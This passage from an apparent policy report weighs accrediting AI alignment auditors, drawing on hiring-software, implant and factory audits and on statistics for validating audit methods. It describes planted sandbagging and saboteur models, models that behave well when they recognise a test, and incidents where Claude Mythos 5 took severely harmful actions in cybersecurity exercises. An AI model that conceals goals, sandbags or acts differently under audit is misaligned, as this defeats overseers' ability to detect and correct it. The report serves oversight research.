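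These results don't necessarily contradict the midwifery study. Most of the modern studies compare strict rules with slightly looser ones in occupations where nearly everyone already has basic training. The midwifery laws set a minimum where there had been none, which is where a standard should help most in Leland's model of a market with hidden quality. Alignment auditing has no minimum yet, so the early laws are the better comparison in that respect. The accounting example is a reason not to add requirements just because they are easy to check. A rule that cut entrants by 15% would be particularly harmful in a field with only a few hundred full-time specialists.

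In other respects the comparison with midwives is poor. Alignment auditors have no precaution as well proven as hand-washing was for midwives. Reading the worst transcripts helped one researcher identify saboteurs, but that was one small experiment. Midwifery boards could also learn from death records, because a mother's death was evident even when its cause was unclear, whereas a model that conceals its goals may leave no record of the auditor's failure. Economists needed decades of data on deaths across many states to find an effect of 6 or 7%. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so nobody could detect such a small improvement from auditing them.

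Childbed fever is just as dangerous when an inspector is present. A midwife might wash more carefully while being watched, but the death rate among her patients would still reflect how she usually worked. Alignment auditors need a similar measure of how models usually behave, such as records of ordinary use, though these will show only the failures that somebody notices.

### New York's audits of hiring software

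New York City ran something close to an experiment in setting the audit method without accrediting the auditors. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year. It also requires employers to publish a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

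Every audit must include an "impact ratio", which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. In one of the city's examples, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants, or about 52%, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, or about 44%. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the New York law sets no pass mark.

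The rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of impartial judgement who hasn't worked on the tool and doesn't work for, or have a financial stake in, the employer or the vendor. They don't require any training, experience or exam. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules also let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

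Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits of their hiring tools, spending up to half an hour on each site. In *Null Compliance*, they report that the search and a follow-up survey found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer gives its output more weight than any other factor, lets it overrule other conclusions or relies on it alone, and employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether a company is exempt or hiding a bad audit.

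Of the 386 impact ratios in those reports, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market would fall below 0.8, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. The small number of low ratios may reflect which audits were published rather than how fair the tools were. Publishing a low ratio could help someone sue the employer, while the fine for not publishing starts at no more than $500 and can rise to $1,500 a day.

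### Audits that met the rules and revealed little

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In this larger set, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count because a single audit contains many ratios, and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to be included in the 53%.

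The city's formula is a minimum, but almost every audit reported results only for the sex and race categories that the law requires, leaving out age and disability. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports from interviews that some auditors also offered clients help with data governance or training in AI ethics, and that several said the law had given companies a reason to adopt broader ethical practices for AI and data. But the published results suggest that the legal minimum became the normal audit.

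The formula can also miss bias in who gets an interview. For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above it. An auditor who followed the rules exactly would report an impact ratio of 1, meaning no difference between the groups. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and these are 16 men and 4 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

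Missing data can also make the reported ratios wrong. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 out of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.9. If another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, and all of them were women the tool rejected, the true selection rate for women would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that under extreme assumptions like this, 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

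A few audits tested almost nothing. The rules allow invented test data when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports relied on such data. In one, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random-number generator. In another, the data gave every group the same selection rate. These audits included the required tables and ratios, but the numbers may have been unrelated to how the tool treated real applicants.

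A fixed formula didn't even make audits uniform. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the rate of the most-selected group, yet 54% of audits contained at least one ratio above 1. Auditors had interpreted the comparison group differently. One interviewee in *Auditing Work* said an auditor acting in bad faith could easily choose the rows of data that gave excellent results. Another described a client that had no records of applicants' sex and assumed half were women.

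Early signs of entrenchment are mixed. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm built around the city's required tests, the kind of investment that can make a method harder to replace. They sell a service based on those tests, but they still criticise the law's limits and want other places to write better laws. Three years of enforcement is too short to show whether the formula will stay in use once better ones exist.

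### Who checks the auditors

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a New York State Comptroller audit, published in December 2025, found the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". City staff had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's team found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. City staff had not consulted the city's technology office, though it was available to help. Complaints were no better a safeguard, because 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department.

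The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has since become more aggressive in general, with more money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. Stricter enforcement could produce more audits and fewer blank entries, but it would not change what the required ratio measures.

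New York's experience supports both sides of the dispute over accrediting alignment auditors now. The random scores are a reason to accredit, since a basic statistics exam should have excluded anyone who considered them an audit. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues recommend standards and oversight for auditors for similar reasons. But the impact ratio, which was meant to be the minimum, became the whole audit for many companies, and that is a reason to wait. A government could act on both lessons by testing auditors' general skills without prescribing a single measure of alignment.

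The Comptroller's findings are especially relevant to California, whose Government Operations Agency will have to judge the expertise of independent verification organisations. New York's staff missed most of the problems in audits based on simple division, and California's staff would have to assess harder claims, about deception in models that the agency itself may not be able to test.

Some of New York's problems should be easier to avoid in Illinois, where thresholds for computing power and revenue leave a company less room to declare itself exempt, and publication rules make an unfavourable audit harder to hide.

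Other problems would be worse for alignment auditors than for auditors of hiring tools. A hiring tool gives a CV the same score for an auditor as for an employer. Three quarters of the New York audit reports could therefore use records of the tool's past decisions, which were a fair guide to its behaviour wherever the data were complete. Alignment auditors who examine a model before release have few such records, and the model may detect that it is being tested and respond differently. If a law prescribed the test questions, as New York's prescribed the ratio that auditors calculate, a model could pass the official audit every year while behaving differently in ordinary use.

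## Whether a credential would create false assurance about a model

A model that passes an official audit but behaves differently in ordinary use is more dangerous if people trust the audit. People have false assurance when they are more confident in a model than the audit's evidence supports. Opponents of early accreditation fear that credentials would increase false assurance, because an accreditor vouches only for the auditor, but many people will think it has vouched for the model.

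### From a competent firm to a safe model

Suppose an accreditor reviews a firm's staff, records and security and concludes that the firm is competent to audit AI models. The firm audits a model and finds no hidden goal. The developer announces that an accredited auditor has examined the model, a newspaper reports that it passed an independent safety audit, and a hospital that wants to buy the model records it as safe.

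An accreditor may truthfully certify that a firm is competent to audit, and a hospital may wrongly infer that the firm's audit is reliable and then that the model is safe. A competent firm's audit is still unreliable if its method is weak. Accredited crime laboratories, for example, used hair comparison, which was a weak method. Even a reliable audit doesn't guarantee that a model is safe, because good methods miss some misaligned models. The auditor may also have examined a different version of the model, without the tools and patient records that the hospital will give it.

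Developers can already obtain a certificate that could easily create false assurance about a model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that auditors certifying a company against ISO/IEC 42001 check whether management processes exist, not whether the staff understand their AI systems. A customer who sees only the word "certified" could easily assume the audit covered much more.

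Apollo Research, which itself audits AI models, accepts that audits could do more harm than good by creating false confidence. Auditors might misjudge how much a test can prove, or developers might deliberately use an audit as cover. Developers might also neglect their own safety work because they expect auditors to catch any problems.

### The expectation gap

Accountants have studied a similar problem for half a century. In 1974 Carl Liggio, general counsel of the accounting firm Arthur Young, used the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what auditors and readers of company accounts expect an audit to achieve. A clean audit opinion means the auditor has reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatements, but the company may still be in poor financial health.

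Many people misunderstand what financial auditors do. *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), by the accountants' association ACCA, surveyed 11,000 members of the public in 11 countries. Only 34% correctly identified what an auditor does, and 55% agreed that companies wouldn't fail if auditors did their job properly. ACCA found little evidence that the gap between what the public expects of auditors and what they do had narrowed since 1974, partly because the public expects more as auditors become able to do more.

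In *The audit expectation gap* (2020), Reiner Quick reviewed 88 survey-based articles. Readers of audit reports often assume that an audit gives absolute assurance or that the auditor checked everything, although auditors often work from samples. The most common misunderstanding is about fraud. Readers expect auditors to find it, but fraud is harder to detect than an honest mistake because the people responsible hide it. Alignment audits are likely to disappoint the public in the same way, because the models people most want auditors to catch are those that conceal their goals, which are also the hardest to catch.

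Better conduct by auditors would close only part of the gap. One analysis that Quick describes divides the gap into three parts. In a 2017 survey in Libya, unreasonable expectations accounted for 36% of it, standards that require too little for 49%, and auditors who fall short of the standards for 15%. This is one survey, from a group of journals that Quick considers weaker on average, so the exact shares mean little for AI. But rules on auditors' conduct mainly address the third part and would leave the other two largely unchanged.

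Blaming the public also gives auditors an easy excuse. ACCA admits that some accountants may have used the public's ignorance to resist legitimate calls for change. Alignment auditors could do the same by saying, whenever they miss a problem, that nobody should have expected them to find it.

### What a clean audit shows

How much confidence a clean audit justifies depends on three numbers: *m*, the chance before the audit that the model has serious hidden misalignment; *s*, the method's sensitivity; and *f*, its false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is misaligned after a clean audit is

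m(1 − s) / [m(1 − s) + (1 − m)(1 − f)]

Suppose 10% of models are misaligned (*m*) and a method wrongly flags 10% of sound models (*f*). Of 1,000 models, 100 are misaligned and 900 are sound. A method with 50% sensitivity passes 50 of the misaligned models and 810 of the sound ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50 in 860 chance of being misaligned, or about 5.8%. With 90% sensitivity the chance falls to about 1.2%. With 10% sensitivity it stays at 10%, because the method flags sound and misaligned models equally often, so passing gives no information about whether a model is misaligned.

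All these inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows how many frontier models have hidden goals and the success rates measured so far come from planted faults. The formula can still measure false assurance. Someone who believes an audit has 90% sensitivity when it really has 50% will put the risk at 1.2% instead of 5.8%, understating it nearly fivefold.

False assurance does more damage if people act on it. Developers have other safeguards, such as monitoring a model's actions or limiting its access to important systems, and they may relax these after a clean audit. Suppose that every misaligned model causes harm unless a safeguard stops it, and that the safeguards stop a share *k* of the harm. The remaining risk is

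(chance that the model is misaligned) × (1 − k)

With *k* at 60%, the risk before the audit is 10% × 0.4 = 4%. The table shows the risk for a model that has passed.

| Sensitivity of the audit | Chance of misalignment after a clean audit | Risk if safeguards still stop 60% of harm | Risk if safeguards now stop only 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 4% | 8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 2.3% | 4.65% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 1% |

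With 50% sensitivity, the audit would have nearly halved the risk if everyone had kept their safeguards. Because they relaxed them, a model that passes is slightly more dangerous than an unaudited one was. In the group of 1,000, the developers have held back 140 models, 90 of them sound, and 40 models still cause harm, as many as without an audit. They could have relaxed the safeguards a little and still gained something, but once the safeguards stop less than about 31% of harm, a model that passes is riskier than an unaudited one was. With 90% sensitivity, the developers could remove every other safeguard and the risk would still fall from 4% to 1.2%.

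The calculation may make weak audits look better than they are. Apollo Research warns that the models that pass every test may be the best deceivers. If so, the 50 misaligned models that passed would also be better than average at evading a monitor, and the safeguards would stop less than 60% of their harm even if nobody relaxed them.

### Implants with a certificate

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a certificate that covered much less than patients probably assumed. European law required a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has designated for such work, to carry out an assessment, and let the manufacturer choose which one. PIP chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which approved the company's quality system in 1997 and the implant's design in 2004. In March 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had filled many implants with a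 silicone gel that wasn't in the approved design. PIP had been doing this since October 2002.

TÜV examined PIP's documents and, according to the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, made eight visits to its premises between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It never ordered an inspection of the implants. PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming, so the factory appeared compliant during audits. Auditors fear that an AI model might similarly behave well only while it is being observed.

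Yet the evidence was in the company's own accounts. PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but didn't add false purchases of the approved one. In 2004 it bought no approved gel but made about 20,000 implants that required it. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, accepted in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) that this was an obvious anomaly. It should have led to an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud.

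Courts disagreed about how much a certifier had to do. Two German courts rejected a patient's claim, and the second held that announced visits were enough when there was no reason for suspicion. The EU's highest court then ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence of a problem. It also held that notified bodies exist to protect device users, according to its press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017).

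In France, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015. In a later judgment, the same court found against TÜV and awarded 13,456 women a provisional €3,000 each for anxiety (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duties, but sent the question of damages to another court because the judges in Aix had held TÜV responsible for implants dating from before the fraud began.

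TÜV argued that comparing gel purchases with production was complicated and necessary only if something already looked wrong. It also argued that until late 2009 PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers'. Even if TÜV had won, patients would have been misled, because the rules required the certifier to check a quality system and a design, while a patient would naturally assume that somebody had checked what was in the implant.

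### A factory certified three weeks before a fire

On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed about 260 people. The Italian firm RINA had certified the factory against SA8000, a voluntary standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. RINA issued the certificate on 20 August, according to *Q & A* (2012) by Social Accountability International, the body responsible for the standard.

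OECD Watch reports that the accreditation agency for SA8000 had approved RINA itself to issue certificates, and that RINA used a Karachi subcontractor for the audit. Two inspectors spent several days at the site, according to the Worker-Driven Social Responsibility Network, which campaigns for a different way of enforcing workers' rights. Workers later told the *New York Times* that they had to lie to foreign buyers' auditors about their conditions. Survivors described locked emergency exits and barred windows.

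RINA (2018) maintains that the factory met the standard when it was audited, about two months before the fire, and that photographs and other evidence suggest conditions had changed since. RINA won't release the audit report, for legal reasons, so outsiders can't check this. The certificate was no evidence that workers could get out of the building in September, whether it had gone out of date within weeks, as RINA's account implies, or the auditors had overlooked serious dangers, as its critics say.

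The owners' lawyer still cited the certificate in their defence, according to a *New York Times* article archived by News Sniffer. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* contains the argument that neither the owners nor the factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, had an incentive to make the building safer once it had a certificate. This is the effect of relaxed safeguards in the calculation above, but the argument comes from critics of such audits, and nobody has shown what KiK or the owners would have done without the certificate.

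The inquiries into the fire settled less than those into PIP. ECCHR, a legal group that works with the victims' families, reported in *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan* (2016) that the body behind SA8000 investigated, arranged unannounced fire inspections at other SA8000-certified factories in Pakistan and temporarily stopped issuing certificates there. RINA says the accreditation agency later revised the standard significantly, especially on fire safety. Italian prosecutors also opened an investigation. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*, the families and several campaign groups complained under the OECD's guidelines for companies, but RINA refused to sign the agreement that resulted from mediation.

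In 2020 a Karachi court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately. A better audit might not have prevented it, but open exits could have saved many of the people inside.

These two cases can't show how often certificates mislead, because they are famous for having gone wrong. RINA alone had certified 540 factories. Richard Locke, a political scientist who has studied factory monitoring, gave a broader judgement in Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster*, saying that a decade or more of private monitoring had not by itself produced large and lasting improvements in most supply-chain factories. The two cases do show that a certifier with credentials can still give false assurance. TÜV's designation required independence and scientific expertise, and RINA was accredited.

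### Audits mislead without credentials too

Supporters of accreditation can reply that the hospital in the earlier example would probably also have trusted an "independent audit" by an unaccredited firm. Apollo Research suggests licensing auditors as a remedy for false confidence, since licensing could stop lax firms from giving models undeserved seals of approval.

A credential may raise the average sensitivity of audits by excluding the worst firms, but it may also make people rely on audits more. Suppose that unaccredited audits have 30% sensitivity and that developers respond to a clean audit by relaxing their safeguards from 60% to 50%. The risk for a model that passes is then about 4.0%. If accreditation raises sensitivity to 50% but leads developers to relax their safeguards to 20%, the risk rises to 4.65% even though the audits are better. If they relax their safeguards only to 40%,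 the risk falls to 3.5%.

Nobody has measured either effect for alignment audits. If the accreditor's exam didn't identify better auditors, only the extra trust would remain.

### Whether readers notice the limits

Auditors could try to prevent false assurance by stating in each report what they examined, how confident they are and what they didn't test. Financial auditors have tried longer reports, with disappointing results. In surveys, expanded reports sometimes narrowed the gap between what people expect of an audit and what it provides, but could also create new misunderstandings, according to Quick. Experiments are better evidence because researchers can compare the beliefs of readers given different versions of a report. Quick concludes from experiments in the United States, Britain, New Zealand and Germany that the benefit of a revised or expanded report is "questionable". Teaching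 readers about audits worked better, but surveys suggest it only narrows the gap.

One reason a credential could create false assurance is that few people see the audit report. ACCA quotes Britain's competition authority as saying that most people will never read an auditor's opinion on a company's accounts. A disclosure in the report can't correct the impression of someone who has read only a headline.

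Readers can learn to tell a weaker check from a stronger one. In an Australian experiment that Quick cites, people understood that an accountant's review, which is more limited than an audit, gave less assurance. This modestly supports the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, provided the levels have names that outsiders can understand, which "AAL-1" probably is not.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether such disclosures change what people believe about an AI model. An experiment like this would be cheap to run. Researchers could give hospital buyers, insurers and officials the same audit result, with and without an accreditation mark and a statement of the method's sensitivity, and ask how likely they think the model is to be misaligned. They could compare the answers with the figure from the formula.

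A test of whether a credential creates false assurance should focus on the people whose decisions change the risk. Millions of investors and savers misunderstand company audits, but the safeguards on a frontier model depend mostly on a few developers, their large customers and some regulators. Teaching these few hundred people what a clean audit means is realistic. It may not be enough, because developers gain from relaxing safeguards and may do so even if they understand the audit's limits.

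A regulator could address that directly by forbidding developers to remove a safeguard based only on a clean audit, unless the auditor had measured the method's error rates and they were low enough to justify the removal. In the example with 50% sensitivity, this rule would keep the risk at 2.3% instead of letting it rise to 4.65%, regardless of what anyone believed about the credential.

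## What evidence of validity should come before certification

An auditor can state a method's error rates only if someone has measured them, and a certifier must decide how much measurement is enough. Whether the method works when used competently (its validity) is a separate question from whether a particular auditor can use it, and both need answers.

### A valid method and a skilled auditor

An auditor's chance of finding a flaw is roughly the method's sensitivity when used competently, multiplied by the share of that sensitivity the auditor achieves. Suppose one auditor uses a method with 40% sensitivity and achieves 95% of that, finding 38% of flaws. Another uses a method with 90% sensitivity, makes many mistakes and achieves only 60% of that, but still finds 54% of flaws. An exam on correct procedure would rank the first auditor higher.

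A test of auditors proves little until someone has tested their method. If the test's answer key comes from the method itself, auditors who repeat the method's mistakes will pass. For this reason, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, the 2016 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, treats a method's foundational validity separately from an examiner's skill.

Planted models let auditors' conclusions be checked against independently known answers, but a failure could be due to the auditors or to their methods. After the sandbagging experiment, in which the auditors did worse than guessing, Taylor and colleagues tried further techniques with the answers known. They found no strong evidence that any of these would have won the game, which suggests that the methods were more to blame than the team. A success can also depend on the auditor's skill. In the saboteur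 experiment, the person who classified all five models correctly was Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, according to Treutlein and colleagues. The result is evidence of what the method can do in expert hands, but not of how well a newly trained auditor would use it.

Testers could separate the quality of a method from the skill of the team using it by giving several teams the same method and each team several methods. If every team misses the same flaws with a method, the method is probably at fault. Skill matters if some teams find far more flaws than others with the same method.

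Audit frameworks are often published with much less evidence. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried their framework on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, then interviewed six experts. The researchers distinguish usability from effectiveness, which is how far using the framework causes the desired result, such as finding problems. They describe their evidence on both as early and ask for larger and longer studies. Evidence like this is a good reason to fund a larger trial but is too weak to support certification.

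### What to measure

| Evidence | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and false-alarm rate | Mix flawed and sound models, tell only the testers which are which, and count the auditors' misses and false alarms |
| Agreement between teams | Give independent teams the same models and access, and compare their verdicts after correcting for chance |
| Repeatability | Have a second team redo a finished audit from its written protocol |
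| Performance on new kinds of flaw | Score the method separately on flaws that its developers never used |
| Performance when the model may recognise the test | Use models that hide their flaw when they suspect a test, and compare detection rates |
| Later incidents | Compare every serious incident with the model's earlier audit |

Testers can count an auditor's errors only if they know which models are flawed. Taylor and colleagues required each sandbagger to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with its password than without it, and required the difference to be statistically significant. Establishing that a model is sound is harder. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove their original model's existing odd habits, so an auditor could report a real problem and have it marked wrong. In the saboteur experiment, one of the two supposedly sound models gave a clearly false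 report while acting as a monitor. Testers should therefore define in advance which flaws count, and have a referee check any others that auditors report.

Raw agreement between teams can look impressive when flaws are rare. Suppose two teams each examine 100 models and flag 10. They would agree on about 82 models by chance, because both clear most of them. If they actually agree on 88, a standard correction called Cohen's kappa gives

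(0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In this example the teams agree on only four of the models that either of them flagged. Real cases could supply such comparisons too. Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5's conduct in the AISI tests alongside an independent report on AISI's website. Pairs of reports like these would be more useful if both teams recorded their verdicts before seeing each other's.

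A repeat audit tests whether someone else can reach the same result from the written record. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their procedures, evidence and reasoning in enough detail to make this possible, and suggest that they register their questions and criteria before testing starts. In METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the developer's own report, so the review was not a repeat audit. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has promised outside evaluators more access.

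Even the same organisation can interpret the same evidence differently the second time. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic described its first three cybersecurity incidents as closer to operational failures, since Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. By 9 September, Anthropic had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence and examined their internal activity. It now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and regretted inferring Claude's beliefs from what Claude had written. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff, which is much closer to repeating the original assessment.

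### Flaws that the developers never used

Developers adjust a method until it works on the examples they have. Its score on those examples therefore overstates how well it works on new ones, just as an exam score overstates what a student knows if they saw the questions beforehand.

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their audit tools on 12 of their 56 models with planted behaviours, covering six of the 14 behaviours. The sparse autoencoder's most striking success was on one of those 12, the model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. Better evidence came from a behaviour outside the development set, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Using a tool that has the model write the user's next message, the agent found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. It rarely found the behaviour with ordinary chat.

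A certifier should ask for the two scores separately and rely mainly on the one for new behaviours. It should also choose some behaviours that the method's developers don't know about, because developers who know the categories can prepare for them without seeing the test models.

### How many test models a claim needs

If a method has sensitivity *s*, the chance that it finds the flaw in all of *n* independent models is *s* multiplied by itself *n* times, or sⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least *s*, testers need enough models that a worse method would have had at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

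n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln s

To show 90% sensitivity, testers need 29 flawed models, and the method must detect the flaw in every one. A method that misses one or two can still qualify, but only in a larger trial.

| Sensitivity to show | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 models | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The same numbers apply to false alarms. An auditor who examines 29 sound models without flagging any has shown a false-alarm rate below 10%, so testing both error rates to this standard takes at least 58 models.

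Small trials provide little evidence of a method's accuracy. Three successes in three trials show with 95% confidence only that sensitivity exceeds about 37%, because a method with 37% sensitivity would still succeed all three times about 5% of the time. The saboteur experiment can't establish more than this about sensitivity, even if its three saboteurs count as independent. The method also correctly cleared both sound models, but at the same confidence level its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78%. The method may be far better than these limits, but a certifier can't assume so.

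A trial that allows no misses will also often fail a good method. A method with a true sensitivity of 95% would get through 29 models without a miss only 23% of the time. With 61 models and two misses allowed, its chance of passing rises to 41%, and it keeps rising as the trial grows. Testers have to fix the number of models and allowed misses beforehand, because otherwise they could keep adding models until the method passed by luck.

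### Why models from one recipe are not independent trials

These calculations assume that each model is an independent test. Suppose researchers plant 60 different flaws by training copies of one base model on invented documents. If that training leaves an obvious trace in the network, a tool that detects the trace will find all 60. The researchers will have learned mostly that the tool detects this trace, and it might still miss every flaw produced by a different kind of training.

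Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If *n* models come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have correlation ρ, they are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent trials. The table applies this to 60 flawed models from three recipes, 20 from each, when the auditors find every flaw.

| Correlation within a recipe | Equivalent independent trials | Sensitivity shown |
|---|---|---|
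| 0 | 60 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 21 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 59% |
| 1 | 3 | 37% |

Nobody has published this correlation for alignment audits, but the choice of recipe clearly affects success. In the experiment with 56 models, average success across tools was more than twice as high for the easiest recipe as for the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark built on a single recipe could create "false confidence". Running the agent 16 times on each model doesn't solve this, because the repeats measure how reliably the agent finds one flaw rather than how many different flaws it can find.

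Existing test models have a lot in common. The main results of that experiment and both sandbaggers in the AISI game come from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B. All five models in the saboteur experiment came from one variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A certifier would do better with 30 models from 30 training recipes than with 300 models from three. The recipes should differ in base model, in how researchers plant the flaw and train the model to conceal it, and preferably in who does the training.

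### Models that may recognise the test

A method can pass all these trials and still fail on a model that behaves well under examination. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) distinguishes construct validity (whether a test measures the intended property) from ecological validity (whether the test resembles real use). Trials on models with planted flaws can establish construct validity for those flaws, but establishing ecological validity requires comparing the test with real use.

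*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) collected records of AISI staff's real work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and asked models to distinguish these from test runs. With an equal number of each, a model that can't tell them apart would be right about half the time. The real tasks also help to show whether a model suspects a test because the environment is artificial or because of the task itself. Auditors can make the environment more realistic, but they may be unable to fix the task, because some of the most dangerous situations involve work that nobody yet gives to models, and a well-informed model could reasonably guess that such a request is a test.

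A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour in response, so testers also need to measure the effect of recognition on behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research that measured this effect. A model showed more covert behaviour when researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less when they introduced such reasoning. A certifier could require results under both conditions and use the worse one.

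The most demanding trial would use planted models that misbehave in ordinary work but behave well when they detect signs of an audit. Treutlein and colleagues propose building such models as a next step. Comparing the auditors' detection rate on these models with their rate on similar models that don't change their behavior during audits would show how much the method depends on the audit going undetected. The result would still be an estimate for planted models, since a naturally deceptive model might use other cues.

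### Comparing incidents with earlier audits

Incidents are the only evidence on this list that comes from flaws nobody planted. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic concluded that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe, although earlier system cards had described milder forms. The audits succeeded if the auditor only had to identify the tendency, but failed if the auditor had to anticipate its severity. Someone should choose between these scoring rules before the next incident, because afterwards auditors will prefer the more lenient rule and their critics will prefer the stricter one.

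A larger sample would not have fixed those audits, because Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. In a later simulation of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. At that rate, two runs of the scenario before release would have had a 96% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. At the rate in the AISI tests, nine of 43 runs, 13 runs would have been enough for a 95% chance. The sample-size formula covers only the kinds of flaws included in the trial, so a certifier has to judge separately whether those are the right kinds.

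Auditors could make incidents more informative by recording, for each model, their estimate of the chance that a named kind of serious incident will come to light within a year. If 100 audits each put it at 2%, about two incidents should follow, and ten would be strong evidence of overconfidence. A good record would prove less, because people may not notice a model's misconduct and few frontier models exist. Collecting 100 audits could take many years, and by then the early ones would concern obsolete models.

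### When validation should lapse

A method validated on last year's models may miss more misbehavior in this year's without any change in its results. Suppose an older model does 90 tasks properly and misbehaves in 10 others. The audit catches five of the 10 and leaves the five it misses out of its count, so it reports 90 good results out of 95, or 95%. A newer model also does 90 tasks properly but misbehaves in 25 others, and it conceals this better, so the audit catches only a fifth of them. The audit again finds five cases and reports 95%, but the true share of tasks done properly has fallen from 90% to 78%.

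*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proves that if an audit only adds the failures it finds to those already known, its estimate of alignment can never be too low. An auditor who knows the detection rate can correct the estimate. For example, five failures found at a detection rate of one fifth imply 25 in total. Without that rate, the auditor can conclude only that true alignment is no higher than the audited figure. In the paper's toy model, true alignment falls from 90.0% to 47.8% as scale increases, but the audited figure can stay roughly constant if detection worsens at a matching rate. According to the paper, detection might instead improve with scale, which would narrow the gap.

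Improvement between models can be equally hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs in the simulated incident, well below Mythos 5's rate. They may be better behaved, but the scenario copied a situation in which Mythos 5 had already failed. Separately, Anthropic warns that the scenarios in its automated audits often contain details tailored to the models its researchers were working with. Differences between models may therefore partly reflect that nobody has found the version of the scenario in which the newer one would fail.

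Validation should expire on a fixed date, or earlier if something the method depends on changes. For example, a developer might release a model built on a new base model or train on the audit's scenarios, or a model might write down less of its reasoning when the method relies on reading it. METR currently estimates that the length of tasks models can do grows about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year, so six months is a more cautious limit than a year.

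Most renewals could use a smaller test than the full trial. Testers could plant flaws in ten versions of the new model and renew the method's certification if auditors found flaws in at least eight. A method that still had 90% sensitivity would pass 93% of the time, and one that had fallen to 50% would pass about 5% of the time. This test would usually catch a large drop in sensitivity but often miss a modest one, because a method at 80% would still pass about two times in three. A full trial with new recipes would therefore still be necessary every few renewals.

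### Who could hold the test models

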